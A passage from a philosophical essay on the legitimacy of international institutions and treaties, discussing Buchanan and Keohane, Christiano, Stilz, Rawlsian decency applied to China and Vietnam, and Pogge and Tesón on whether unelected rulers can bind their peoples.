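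The legitimacy of international rules can't come from a worldwide democracy, because none exists. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the world lacks the shared public debate that democracy needs, and that there is no agreement that a global government would be a good idea.

### The standard they propose

In place of universal consent, they would ask four things of an institution besides the support of democracies:

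- *Minimal moral acceptability*: it does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which are close to those on Rawls's short list.
- *Comparative benefit*: it provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do significantly better without excessive costs of switching.
- *Integrity*: there is no gross and regular gap between what it does and its own procedures and goals.
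- *Openness to criticism*: it gives outsiders the information they need to judge it, defends its controversial decisions in public, and can revise both its goals and the terms on which it answers for its conduct.

Rawls used his criteria to judge societies, while Buchanan and Keohane use theirs to judge institutions. An agency that tracks epidemics can therefore pass their test even if one of its member states jails dissidents.

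Members' conduct at home can still matter when it gives them an interest in a body doing its job badly. The United Nations Commission on Human Rights, which Libya chaired in 2003, lost its credibility because its members included notorious abusers, who had such an interest. A one-party state that helps to write rules for air traffic does not, since bad rules could make its own planes crash.

The main example of lost integrity is the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme. It let Iraq, then under sanctions, sell $64.2 billion of oil to pay for food and other humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. Buchanan and Keohane were most troubled by the charge that the UN's overseers had ignored its accountability procedures.

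Openness matters so much because outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets the first three criteria. Buchanan and Keohane compare these outsiders to someone buying a used car. If the seller won't let a mechanic look at it, the buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong. Outsiders rely on journalists, campaigners and researchers to collect information and piece it together. An official who doesn't know how much these people have found out has a reason to behave well.

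This scrutiny works best where independent groups are free to investigate. Groups in London or Nairobi can study the institution's headquarters, but they will learn much less about how its rules affect people in a country that bans independent organisations. Buchanan and Keohane also admit that openness has drawbacks, because negotiators who bargain in public may take extreme positions to impress their supporters. They want a very strong presumption of openness, which an institution can sometimes rebut.

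The first three criteria are not strict requirements. The more of them an institution meets, and the better it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. It can fail one or two and still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, doing without it would be bad enough, and it is able and willing to correct the fault.

### Fair agreements among representative states

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano gives consent a larger role. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, he describes his project as an attempt to realise cosmopolitan and democratic principles as far as possible while recognising that states are central to international politics. In *Symposium on Thomas Christiano's Views on the Legitimacy of the International Order*, Martí calls the resulting model a "fair democratic association of states". Álvarez (2016) explains that Christiano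 prefers this model to democratising international bodies directly because he considers it the best feasible option.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Christiano and Stefan Sciaraffa sets out the principle that an institution is legitimate to the extent that highly representative states, most of them democracies, have agreed to it after fair negotiation and it does not systematically undermine basic human interests and rights. Under this principle, others should respect a state's refusal if it rests on reasonable disagreement, but need not respect an unreasonable one.

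Fair negotiation is hard even among democracies. If talks fail, a small poor country usually loses more than a large rich one, so it has to settle for less. It also cannot send as many lawyers and experts.

Governments that do not represent their people pose a further problem, because there may be nobody in the negotiations to speak for those people's interests. Christiano and Sciaraffa report the reply that almost all states respond to their subjects to some degree, and that no other international institution is likely to do better soon. This is a reasonable argument for dealing with states in general, but it gives little reason to think that Veldania's government will speak for the people it has jailed. The entry suggests that, on this principle, the present international system may have some legitimacy but be "not very legitimate".

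David Lefkowitz reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016), a reply to Christiano, he argued that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a free and fair agreement.

Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, divides states more sharply. Republicans of his kind think that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it. They call this domination. Gädeke (2016) explains that Pettit extends the protection against domination only to representative states, which he describes as "fit to speak for their people". An ineffective or oppressive state has no claim to that protection in its own right. Gädeke notes that Rawls divided states in much the same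 way, though Pettit's test would probably exclude Kazanistan, whose people can complain to their rulers but cannot control them.

Gädeke thinks Pettit's division is a mistake. She argues that if outsiders dominate a state, they also dominate its people, at least in the people's power to set up a government of their own. If the ten richest democracies could dictate Veldania's laws, for example, a successful revolution there would not free Veldanians from that control.

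### Stilz's four conditions

Anna Stilz goes furthest in working out who should speak for people whose government does not represent them. Stilz (2024), in *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, expects that the world will eventually need institutions with power to make binding climate law. She argues that such an institution would be legitimate if it met four conditions:

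1. The world needs it to define and enforce forms of cooperation that are morally mandatory, because they secure equal self-determination for individuals and peoples.
2. Its laws meet minimal conditions of justice.
3. A qualified majority of representatives of the world's peoples has authorised it.
4. Its authority is limited, so that peoples can still arrange their own institutions according to their own priorities and values.

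She uses "legitimate" to mean that the institution may make rules and penalise those who break them, and that others must not obstruct it. She leaves open whether everyone has a duty to obey.

Stilz starts from each person's interest in avoiding "alien coercion", meaning force that bears no relation to the judgements and values of those subject to it. She voted for John Kerry in 2004 but accepted George W. Bush as president because she accepted the procedure that chose him. If a foreign army had installed Bush, he would have been an alien ruler to her, even if his policies had been the same.

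In her view, a people's right to govern itself does not include a right to ruin other peoples. Rich countries whose emissions make island states uninhabitable cannot call those emissions an internal matter. But countries can reasonably disagree about whether to limit warming to 1.5 or 2 degrees, or how much more past polluters should do, so they need a common institution to decide.

The third condition separates Stilz from those who judge institutions mainly by results. Suppose the United States, the European Union and China wrote climate rules and forced everyone else to follow them. Stilz would object even if the rules worked, for the same reason that most democrats object to a benevolent dictator. The excluded peoples would live under laws made by others, who had treated their judgement as worthless.

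She wants peoples to be represented, rather than individual voters, partly because worldwide majorities could easily overlook a small country. For example, if engineers cooled the planet by reflecting sunlight, most people might benefit while rainfall failed in a few places. Voters in the Netherlands know little about farming in the Central African Republic, and someone who does should be able to speak.

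Stilz argues that a government may speak for its people if it protects basic justice, responds to public opinion, and gives the people some way to withdraw its authority to rule. She says this does not require Western-style elections, political parties or competition for office. But she also says that a state represents its citizens' shared commitments only if it protects free expression, free association and public dissent. A one-party state therefore seems to qualify only if its people have a way to remove their rulers and are free to campaign for doing so. Kazanistan would fail because it offers no way to remove its rulers. Stilz does not name a country that would pass without elections.

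Governments that fail these tests may not authorise climate law. Their citizens still have a claim to be heard, and Stilz thinks international society has no right to legislate without consulting them. She proposes that "surrogate representatives", such as people from major civil society groups, take part alongside the representatives of states that pass.

She does not say who would choose the surrogates, which is a serious gap. A repressive government can ban independent groups, approve a few that repeat its views, or jail anyone who volunteers. Exiles are freer to speak, but they may have lost touch with people at home, who can dismiss neither the exiles nor the government.

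Her terminology also obscures a difficulty. She classes every state that fails to represent its people, or to secure basic justice for them, as an "unreasonable non-cooperator", even a one-party state that is eager to cut emissions and would do so faster than most democracies. She has no separate category for a government that mistreats its people but would keep its agreements, though this is the hard case for anyone who wants common rules.

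Stilz would make a law binding on every people once a qualified majority has approved it. That majority might have to include most peoples in both rich and poor regions, or most indigenous peoples. If a state refused to comply and a public process had shown its objections to be unreasonable, other states could impose tariffs on it, but they could not interfere directly with its rule inside its own territory. She leaves the question of whether any of this is feasible now to later work.

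### A rule for dangerous laboratories

Suppose twelve countries have laboratories that make viruses more contagious in order to study them. Ten are democracies, and the other two are Kazanistan and Veldania. Each year there is a one in fifty chance that a virus will escape and start a pandemic. The twelve governments agree to stricter containment and surprise inspections by a new agency, which reduce the chance to one in five hundred. Veldania's officials write much of the section on inspections. At their insistence, the agency will send its reports only to the twelve governments.

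Buchanan and Keohane could accept the agency as long as the democracies continued to consent, because it abuses nobody and its benefit is enormous. Veldania's signature would add nothing to the agency's right to rule. But the director of a Veldanian laboratory would still have a moral reason to let the inspectors in, which her government's consent alone could not have given her.

The secret reports are harder to accept. The agency could argue that publishing them would teach people how to make dangerous viruses, but that justifies withholding the methods, not the number of leaks. If Veldania threatened to leave unless the reports stayed secret, the agency could appeal to the exception for grim alternatives. Buchanan and Keohane do not say how grim the alternative has to be, or how long an institution can claim to be willing to correct a fault without correcting it. Veldania also has an incentive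 to exploit the exception, since the more dangerous its laboratories are, the more secrecy it can demand.

The rule has some legitimacy under Christiano's principle because ten representative governments helped to negotiate it, but it would have more if someone had spoken for the Veldanians. Lefkowitz could add that the rule also has some legitimacy because it prevents pandemics. Neither answer settles what a government should do when inspectors arrive, because both treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, while the government must either admit the inspectors or refuse.

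Pettit's division between states matters more for who may complain of being excluded than for whether the finished rule is legitimate. The democracies may have good reasons to invite Veldania's officials, but the officials have no claim of their own to take part. Gädeke would be more worried if the democracies had written the rule alone and imposed it on Veldania.

Stilz's answer depends on which countries the rule binds. If the twelve also forbade every other country to open such a laboratory, and enforced the ban with tariffs, she would object even if Veldania had taken no part in making the rule, because most of the world's peoples would have had no say. If the rule applied only to the twelve, she would not count the approval of Veldania's council, and would look for surrogates to speak for Veldanians. She offers her four conditions as sufficient for legitimacy, so a rule that fails one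 is not automatically illegitimate, but she argues separately that legitimacy requires representation.

Her conditions concern who authorises a rule, and she does not discuss who may draft it. Veldania's officials could therefore help write the inspection clauses, which they would have to carry out, while others decided whether the clauses became law. But a council that could draft the rule but not approve it might well refuse to open its laboratories.

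## Whether any one-party state is decent in Rawls's sense

Kazanistan is imaginary, so Rawls's case for treating it as an equal applies to real governments only if some real society is decent. China is a hard case because it has large official bodies for consulting the public, but the UN human rights office has found serious abuses there.

Rawls warned that if we set the standards very high, neither decent peoples nor reasonably just constitutional democracies exist. He called his remarks on decent societies conceptual, meaning that they concerned a possible society rather than an actual one. If no one-party state turned out to be decent, his principle of tolerating decent societies would still hold, but it would not apply to any one-party state.

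His caution applies to democracies too. If the United States counts as a liberal people despite falling short of a reasonably just democracy, China should not lose its claim to decency over small departures from the guidelines. Having a single party does not settle whether a state is decent either, because Rawls's criteria do not mention parties. One party could make the final decisions, as Kazanistan's rulers do, while other bodies represent each group.

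### Angle's reformed democratic centralism

The philosopher Stephen Angle thought a decent one-party state might be possible in China. The Chinese constitution requires state bodies to practise democratic centralism, a Leninist principle under which people contribute their views, the leadership decides, and everyone then carries out the decision. In *Decent Democratic Centralism*, Angle (2005) asked whether a reformed version could be legitimate by both the standards of contemporary Chinese political theory and Rawls's standard of decency. He focused particularly on how much pluralism a decent society can allow and which Chinese institutions might make the principle work.

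Angle did not claim that China was already decent. In related work he concluded that democratic centralism, as China then practised it, did not adequately support people's right to take part in politics, but that a reformed version could. He stressed the role consultative institutions might play, drawing on Chinese proposals and on similar bodies in Japan. The comparison with Japan is limited because its advisory councils work alongside free elections and a free press.

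Since then China has expanded consultation, which is part of the reform that interested Angle, but critics now take greater risks both in using it and in speaking independently. In 2015 the Communist Party's Central Committee issued guidelines for wider consultation by legislatures, government departments and local communities. That year police detained or questioned about 300 human rights lawyers and activists. In 2018 the legislature wrote the Party's leadership into the first article of the constitution and removed the two-term limit on the presidency.

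*Popular Sovereignty and Democratic Centralism in the People's Republic of China*, an essay in the journal *Social Text*, argues that democratic centralism produced a form of popular sovereignty in the revolutionary period. It credits the "mass line", the Party's practice of gathering people's views, turning them into policy and taking the policy back to the people. It also points to the direct elections for villagers' committees and local congresses that the Party later sponsored. But the Party decides which views to gather and how to interpret them. This falls short of Rawls's guidelines, which require a group to have a body of its own that can object and get an answer.

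### Competent rulers and the right to rule

Daniel Bell, a Canadian political theorist, defends China's system on different grounds. *The China Model* (2015) argues for political meritocracy, in which a country selects its top leaders for ability and virtue instead of electing them. In the Chinese ideal he describes, officials rise through examinations and decades of local and provincial government, so those who reach the top have a record of governing. Bell favours democracy at the local level, and he acknowledges that the real system falls well short of the ideal, especially because of corruption.

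Some critics doubt that merit explains who gets promoted. The political scientists Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found no evidence in a 2012 study that the Party promoted officials for strong economic growth, though ties to senior leaders did help. But even if Bell were right about promotion, that would not make China decent, because a government of brilliant and honest officials who listened to nobody would be a benevolent absolutism.

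Ci Jiwei, a Chinese philosopher who taught for many years in Hong Kong, objects that good performance can add to rulers' legitimacy but cannot create it. *Thinking the Unthinkable* (Hoerning 2023) sets out his argument. The Party's legitimacy came from the revolution, and Ci thinks it is nearly exhausted, with Xi Jinping as the last credible link to that revolution.

Ci draws on the philosopher Jean Hampton to explain why this makes the regime fragile. A citizen of a democracy can despise the government's laws and still accept the electoral system that produced that government. If she dislikes all the parties, she may still accept the constitution and, more basically, believe that democratic law is better than violence. In China, as the revolution recedes into the past, people can give or withhold consent mainly to laws and policies, so bad results threaten the whole system.

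Ci therefore recommends that the Party lead a gradual democratisation for its own survival. His argument is about stability, and he would accept a "plausible and sustainable semblance" of democracy. Hoerning reports that Ci also thinks it would be undemocratic for China to democratise purely because foreigners demanded it, and that hostility to its political system encourages repression. The latter claim gives some support to Rawls's hope that respect helps reform, though it shows at most that hostility backfires.

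Ci also raises doubts about the rulers' motives. Rawls thought a decent government was viable only if its rulers did not become corrupt, either by favouring the rich or by enjoying power for its own sake. Ci says the Party has in recent decades acted as "a massive apparatus for private appropriation". He also describes citizens for whom slogans such as "serve the people" are empty words. If officials hear them that way too, they lack the sincere belief in the common good that Rawls required.

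### Consultation and reasoned replies

The Chinese government calls its system "whole-process people's democracy", a phrase Xi introduced in 2019. The idea is that people take part all the time, through consultation and oversight as well as elections. Voters directly elect deputies to people's congresses in townships and counties. Those congresses elect the ones above them, and so on up to the National People's Congress, which has nearly 3,000 members and formally holds supreme state power. The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a separate advisory body, has places for eight minor parties, trade unions, women's organisations, ethnic minorities and the officially recognised religions.

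On paper, China's consultation system looks a lot like Kazanistan's. The law normally requires officials to answer a deputy's suggestion within three months, and Article 41 of the constitution gives every citizen the right to criticise officials. The resemblance is weakest in who speaks for each group, because Party departments vet the members of the Consultative Conference and supervise the recognised religious bodies. A Muslim delegate who owes her seat to the Party belongs to the group she represents, as Rawls wanted, but it is hard to know whether she can say what other Muslims want.

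Ordinary complaints sometimes get answers. The political scientists Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help with welfare payments to 2,103 Chinese county governments and published the results in 2016. About a third of the counties replied, and they replied more often if the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials. National consultation can also change a draft law. A 2023 bill would have let police punish people for clothing or speech that hurt "the feelings of the Chinese nation". Lawyers objected publicly, tens of thousands of people sent comments, and the next draft omitted the phrase.

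The situation is different for people who criticise the Party's treatment of a group or try to organise its members. Ilham Tohti, a Uyghur economist in Beijing, ran a website about relations between Uyghurs and the Han Chinese majority. He urged the government to carry out its own law on regional autonomy and said he opposed separatism. In 2014 a court sentenced him to life in prison for separatism.

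Rawls let a decent society confine dissent to a certain framework, and a defender of China could argue that Party leadership is part of that framework. This might justify officials in refusing a demand for multi-party elections, if they explain why. But Tohti was appealing to the framework. Dissenters in a decent society may also renew their protest, so the society cannot imprison them for it.

Rawls's list of rights omits the expression of dissent, so Shang would revise the list and separate societies that respond to dissent from those that repress it. Under Shang's approach, Tohti's case would count directly against China. Under Rawls's own criteria, it counts only as evidence that consultation is failing, unless Tohti's trial or detention also violated a right on the list.

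### Xinjiang and the human rights condition

The strongest evidence against China's decency comes from Xinjiang, a north-western region where Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples make up more than half the population. From 2017 the authorities held large numbers of them in what they called vocational training centres. The UN human rights office received serious allegations about policies there that the government justified as measures against terrorism and "extremism", and it published an assessment on 31 August 2022 (OHCHR 2022). Its staff studied official documents and interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom said they had been held or had worked in the centres.

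The office concluded that China had committed serious human rights violations. Radio Free Asia's *UN human rights chief issues damning report on Chinese abuses in Xinjiang* (2022) quotes its judgement that they "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". The office also found credible both the allegations of patterns of torture or ill-treatment and individual accounts of sexual violence, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN report finds it ‘reasonable to conclude’ forced labour present in Xinjiang* (2022). The forced labour finding in that headline came from the UN's special rapporteur on slavery, who reported separately that month.

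These findings concern core rights on Rawls's short list. Mass detention without proper trial violates the right to liberty, and forced labour is a forced occupation. ISHR's *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*, an explainer by a human rights organisation in Geneva, adds that the UN assessment found a "discriminatory component" in the restrictions. Such discrimination conflicts with Rawls's requirement that the law treat similar cases alike.

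China rejected the assessment in a long reply, which the UN office published with it. The government said the assessment relied on lies by anti-China forces. It said the centres were lawful deradicalisation schools set up after deadly terrorist attacks, and that all the trainees had graduated by the end of 2019. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating the assessment.

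That vote shows which side governments took, but it is weak evidence about whether the findings were true. The attacks were real, but they cannot justify torture or the detention of people who had committed no crime. Forty interviews could not establish how many people the government detained, and "may constitute" is weaker than a court's verdict. But the office also used China's own laws and statistics, and the government could have answered many of the doubts by letting investigators work freely. In August 2024 the office said that many of the problematic laws and policies remained in place.

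If the findings are broadly correct, China fails the human rights condition. A decent society must secure these rights for all its members, even if the people denied them are a small fraction of the population, as they are among China's 1.4 billion. Chinese officials' belief that the law serves the common good would also be unreasonable, even if sincere.

### Aggression and restraint

The evidence on aggression is more mixed. China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The political scientist Taylor Fravel reported in 2005 that China had offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949. Much of China's influence abroad comes through trade and lending, which Rawls's first criterion allows.

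On the other side, an international tribunal ruled in 2016 that China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea had no legal basis. China rejected the ruling, and its coast guard has since used water cannon against Philippine ships. A fight on the Himalayan border in 2020 killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese, and each side blamed the other. Most seriously, China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of 23 million people, and a 2005 law authorises "non-peaceful means" to prevent its permanent separation. China has repeatedly held military exercises around the island.

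Beijing replies that Taiwan is a domestic matter, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. But Rawls's criterion is about respecting other societies, and Taiwan has its own government and a distinct political life, so its legal status does not seem to settle the question. The Chinese public is less united over Taiwan than the official position suggests. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, reports that only a small majority supports military intervention.

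Democracies would also fail a very strict version of this criterion. Rawls listed elected governments that the United States had helped to overthrow, including those of Mossadegh in Iran and Allende in Chile. He treated these as failures by a democracy, and did not conclude that the United States was an outlaw state. It seems unclear from China's conduct so far whether it meets the first criterion, but an unprovoked attack on Taiwan would mean that it does not.

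### What surveys of support can show

Defenders of the Chinese system often point to its popularity. Rawls required the people of a decent society to see their legal duties as fitting their idea of justice and not merely as commands. Popularity is not itself one of his criteria, but high support would be some evidence that this one is met if people were free to say what they thought.

Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys*, tested whether respondents hide their opposition to the party. They ran two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, in June and November 2020, with quotas to match the 2010 census on age, gender, income and province. They first asked directly whether respondents agreed with statements such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". They then used list experiments, which hide individual answers. One randomly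 chosen group sees three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive one.

For example, in Russia in January 2015, people who saw three politicians' names supported 1.11 of them on average, while people who saw the same names plus Vladimir Putin's supported 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81 per cent supported Putin.

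The main Chinese results are these:

| Study and fieldwork | Attitude | Asked directly | List estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13 | Trusts central government | 92% | 88% |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts central government | 90% | 77% |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts local government | 72% | 67% |
| Carter and colleagues, 2020 | Supports Xi's leadership | about 95% | 65–70% |
| Carter and colleagues, 2020 | Government works for the people | 90–94% | about 65% |
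| Carter and colleagues, 2020 | China's system is the best | 85–89% | just over 50% |

The political scientist Wenfang Tang ran the first of these experiments in face-to-face interviews with a nationally representative sample. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 people online. Their list estimates are imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 56 to 97 per cent for trust in the central government. They also found that people who care a lot about making a good impression overstated this trust more than others did, so some of the gap may come from politeness towards authority rather than fear.

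Carter and colleagues regard their own figures as an upper limit on real support, because respondents may still have worried about online surveillance. But list experiments can also make support look too low. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real*, asked Russians about Fidel Castro, whom they had little reason to fear criticising. In 2022, 54 per cent supported him when asked directly, but only 23 per cent did in a list experiment, apparently because people undercount when lists get longer. That 31-point gap is larger than the average gap in Carter and colleagues' Chinese study, which reports it as 28.5 points in one place and 25.5 in another. The main text of the Chinese study reports no comparable test, so its gap does not by itself show that people were hiding opposition.

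Undercounting cannot explain another of its results. When asked directly, only 8 per cent of those unwilling to protest said they feared the consequences. The list experiments suggest that fear would keep nearly 40 per cent of all respondents from protesting, and undercounting would lower that figure. Careless answers could raise it, because people who pick numbers at random add half an item, on average, when the list grows by one, which pulls every estimate towards 50 per cent. Carter and colleagues report that their results hold when they leave out inattentive respondents, so some hidden fear seems likely.

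Ethnic differences support the same conclusion. When asked directly, Han respondents were less likely than members of minorities to say that they supported Xi, but in the list experiments Han respondents were about 20 points more likely to support him. Minorities seem to have hidden their real views more often.

Most Chinese people probably support their government to some degree, and liberals should not assume otherwise, but majority support cannot show that dissenters get a hearing. Among people who took a position, Nicholson and Huang found that 60 per cent supported ending the presidential term limit when asked directly, compared with an estimated 37 per cent in the list experiment, again with a wide margin of error. Whatever the true level of public doubt, hardly any of it reached the National People's Congress, which is supposed to represent the people and which approved the change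 by 2,958 votes to 2.

### Vietnam and other one-party states

Vietnam comes somewhat closer to decency. Its National Assembly rejected the government's proposal for a high-speed railway in 2010, and the public has submitted many comments on major laws. Vietnam has fought no major war since it withdrew from Cambodia in 1989, and nothing there in recent years resembles the mass detention in Xinjiang.

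But Vietnam's Communist Party controls who may stand for the assembly, and the courts punish people who criticise the Party. In 2021 a court in Hanoi sentenced the journalist Pham Doan Trang to nine years in prison for propaganda against the state. The rights Rawls accepted include protection from arbitrary arrest and unfair trials, so cases like hers may count as violations even on his terms. If such cases are too few to amount to systematic abuse, Vietnam is closest to what Rawls called a benevolent absolutism, although "benevolent" is too generous a description.

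North Korea is easier to classify than Vietnam. A UN commission found in 2014 that its government was committing crimes against humanity, which makes it an outlaw state on any reading of Rawls. The differences between the two countries are a reason to judge one-party states individually.

### What follows from each classification

If China were decent, liberal peoples would owe it equal standing, including freedom from sanctions and a part in writing common rules. Few people who accept the findings on Xinjiang could defend classifying China as decent.

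A benevolent absolutism has a weaker claim than a decent society. Rawls held that a society that fulfils human rights is not a proper target for forceful intervention, including economic sanctions. A benevolent absolutism honours only "most" human rights, so it is unclear how far this protection covers it. Liberal and decent peoples could make agreements with it, but they would not owe it membership of the Society of Peoples.

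If China were an outlaw state, it would have no claim to toleration. Rawls allowed intervention in grave cases but did not require it, and a war against a nuclear power would probably harm far more people, including Uyghurs, than it helped. The label applies to the state and its conduct, so it is no reason to think less of Chinese citizens. A democracy could still sign a weapons treaty with China as a *modus vivendi*.

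On the evidence here, China is an outlaw state in Rawls's sense if the abuses in Xinjiang continue as a matter of policy. If they have ended, it is closer to a benevolent absolutism. Investigators with free access could help settle which it is, as could the release of people like Tohti. To become decent, China would also have to protect those who speak against the government and let groups choose some of their own representatives, but it would not have to hold multi-party elections.

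In *Justice and the Rise of China*, Wong (2017) considers whether China is a decent people, then rejects Rawls's framework. Wong would judge societies by how well their people can live, drawing on several theories of human nature, and criticises the household registration system, which puts rural migrants at a disadvantage in the cities where they work. This injustice affects far more people than the detentions in Xinjiang did, but it barely affects how Rawls would classify a society, because a society can treat its migrant workers badly and still honour every right on his list.

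## Whether unelected rulers can bind the people they rule

Rawls argued that a people's decency is enough to make its treaties its own undertakings. If no existing one-party state is decent, this argument applies to none of them, but their treaties could still be binding for other reasons. Similarly, signing a lease is enough to make someone owe money, but people who have signed no lease can owe money too. To conclude that Veldania's treaties are worthless, one would also have to show that *only* well-ordered peoples can bind themselves, which Rawls's argument does not show.

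Other writers have argued directly for something like that claim. They know that under treaty law, as in the Tinoco case, a state's obligations do not depend on how its rulers gained power, but they think the law is wrong.

### The privileges of whoever holds power

In *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right*, Pogge calls the power to transfer ownership of a country's resources the international resource privilege. He introduces it by comparing two thefts. A gang that overpowers a warehouse's guards can sell the goods inside, but its customers do not come to own them. If the same gang overpowers an elected government and sells the country's oil, courts and police everywhere will protect the buyer as the rightful owner. Pogge calls the power to borrow in the country's name the international borrowing privilege. In *Global Institutions and the Role of Resources*, a talk to a trade conference,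 Pogge (2006) added privileges concerning treaties and arms.

In *Poverty and Human Rights*, Pogge complains that other countries grant these powers to anyone who has effective control of a country, regardless of how they acquired that control or what they do with it. When such rulers sign treaties for a country, he writes, they "bind its present and future population".

Pogge is particularly concerned with the incentives this creates. Suppose a colonel is considering a coup in a country with a lot of oil:

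1. If he succeeds, foreign companies will buy the oil from him and foreign banks will lend to him, so he can manage without his subjects' taxes or goodwill.
2. He can spend the money on soldiers and weapons, which makes him harder to remove.
3. He now gains more from pleasing foreign governments and companies than from meeting his subjects' basic needs.
4. Other officers see how much power is worth, and some of them attempt coups or start civil wars of their own.
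5. If a democratic government eventually replaces him, it inherits his debts and has less to spend on the people whose support it needs.

Rich countries have little reason to object, because their banks get the business and their industries get the oil.

The treaty privilege fits this account less well. When Pogge explains how oppressive rulers stay in power, he mentions loans, resource sales and the weapons they pay for. Treaties appear only in a list at the end of the essay. Some treaties strengthen a ruler, for example by bringing him military aid, but a ban on a weapon gives the colonel no money to pay his soldiers. Anyone who objects to his signing it must therefore argue that he had no right to speak for the country.

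That complaint also applies in part to elected governments, which bind people who never chose them. Britons under 65 were too young to vote for the government that ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975. Thomas Jefferson worried about this in 1789, and suggested that public debts should lapse after nineteen years, by which time most of the adults who had contracted them would be dead. Younger Britons' main advantage over Veldanians is that they can vote for a party that promises to leave the convention. So part of the problem with an unelected ruler's treaty is that his subjects cannot revise it while he remains in power.

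### Tesón's rule

In *A Philosophy of International Law*, the legal scholar Fernando Tesón proposes that treaties should bind if and only if a genuinely representative government consented to them. He starts from Kant's idea that international law and domestic justice are fundamentally connected, which he had defended earlier in *The Kantian Theory of International Law* (1992). On this view, a government has authority abroad only because it acts for its people, so a ruler who does not represent them has no such authority.

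International law already allows something similar for former colonies. Under the 1978 Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of Treaties, a newly independent state need not keep the treaties that the colonial power had applied to its territory. When Tanganyika became independent in 1961, Julius Nyerere's government kept Britain's bilateral treaties for two years while it decided which ones it wanted. Tesón could ask why Veldanians should be worse off than Tanganyikans, given that neither had any say. One reply is that a colonial power signs treaties to serve its empire, while Veldania's council at least signs on behalf of Veldania. But this difference holds only if the council had Veldania's interests in mind.

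Awkwardly, the rule releases the ruler as well as his subjects. If the council's promise not to test a weapon creates no treaty obligation, the council breaks no treaty by testing it. One could amend the rule so that the promise binds the council while it governs, but not later governments. Other countries would then have some protection, but it would end when a new and inexperienced government took over the weapons.

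The rule would also remove the legal basis of some valuable agreements. Naticchia tests strict standards for recognition against the Camp David negotiations of 1978. He counts Egypt, which had been under a state of emergency since 1967, as failing such a standard. If Egypt's government was also unrepresentative, Tesón's rule implies that the country's 1979 peace treaty with Israel did not bind it. The official result of President Anwar Sadat's referendum on the treaty, 99.9 per cent in favour, is hard to believe.

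In 2012 Egyptians freely elected Mohamed Morsi, who kept Sadat's peace treaty with Israel even though his Muslim Brotherhood had long opposed it. He may have done so without thinking that Sadat had bound him, since breaking the treaty would have risked a war and a great deal of American aid. His decision suggests that a freely elected successor can have good reasons to keep a treaty even if nobody validly consented to it.

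### Odious debt

The legal doctrine of odious debt is a narrower way of releasing people from what their rulers have signed. Alexander Sack, a Russian jurist exiled in Paris, set it out in 1927. He accepted the usual rule that a new government inherits the debts of the old one, however either came to power. Lawyers usually summarise his exception as follows: a debt is odious if the population did not consent to it, the money did not benefit them, and the lender knew both facts. Sack regarded such a loan as the regime's own debt, which lapses when the regime falls.

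Lack of consent is only one of these conditions, so the doctrine is much weaker than Tesón's rule. If a dictator borrows to build a port and the country gets the port, the debt is not odious. Sack therefore assumed that unelected rulers can normally bind their countries, and looked for cases where they had abused that power.

Governments have rarely relied on the doctrine of odious debt. In 1898 the United States refused to take over debts Spain had charged to Cuba, partly because Spain had used the money to suppress Cuban revolts. Some American officials made a similar argument about Saddam Hussein's debts after the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Creditor governments cancelled 80 per cent of the roughly $39 billion Iraq owed them, but they justified this by Iraq's limited ability to pay. South Africa's first democratic government paid the apartheid regime's debts because it feared repudiating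 them would frighten lenders. The United Nations' International Law Commission considered including odious debt in a draft convention on state succession but left it out.

A new government benefits from calling every inherited loan odious, and if lenders expect this, they will charge honest governments more too. The economists Seema Jayachandran and Michael Kremer suggested in 2006 that an international body should declare a regime odious in advance, so that only later loans would be unenforceable. Pogge had proposed that a new democracy amend its constitution to warn banks that it would not repay loans made to any future ruler who seized power. The article *Pogge on global poverty* (2006) objects that his reforms need extensive international support, which will be hard to obtain. But the law of New York or England governs most international bonds, so these two jurisdictions could do a lot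 without that support.

### Reliance, benefit and renegotiation

People who think unelected rulers can bind their countries often appeal to the interests of the other parties to an agreement. Suppose a neighbour dismantled its missiles because Veldania did the same. If the next Veldanian government rearms, arguing that the council had no mandate, the neighbour has given up its security for nothing. A bank that lent to the council also relied on a promise, but it could have lent to someone else, and it charged interest partly to cover the risk of default. The neighbour had to deal with the council, because only the council controlled Veldania's missiles.

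If an unelected government's promises expired with it, its people would also suffer. Other countries would be reluctant to make long agreements with it, and its people would lose the benefits of secure borders and safe air routes because of a government they did not choose. Posner (2006), in *International Law*, evaluates international law by how well it advances the well-being of everyone in the world, and treats imperfect government as a constraint on what that law can achieve. On this approach, the fact that rulers often fail to serve their people is a reason to design agreements with that in mind, but not necessarily to void them.

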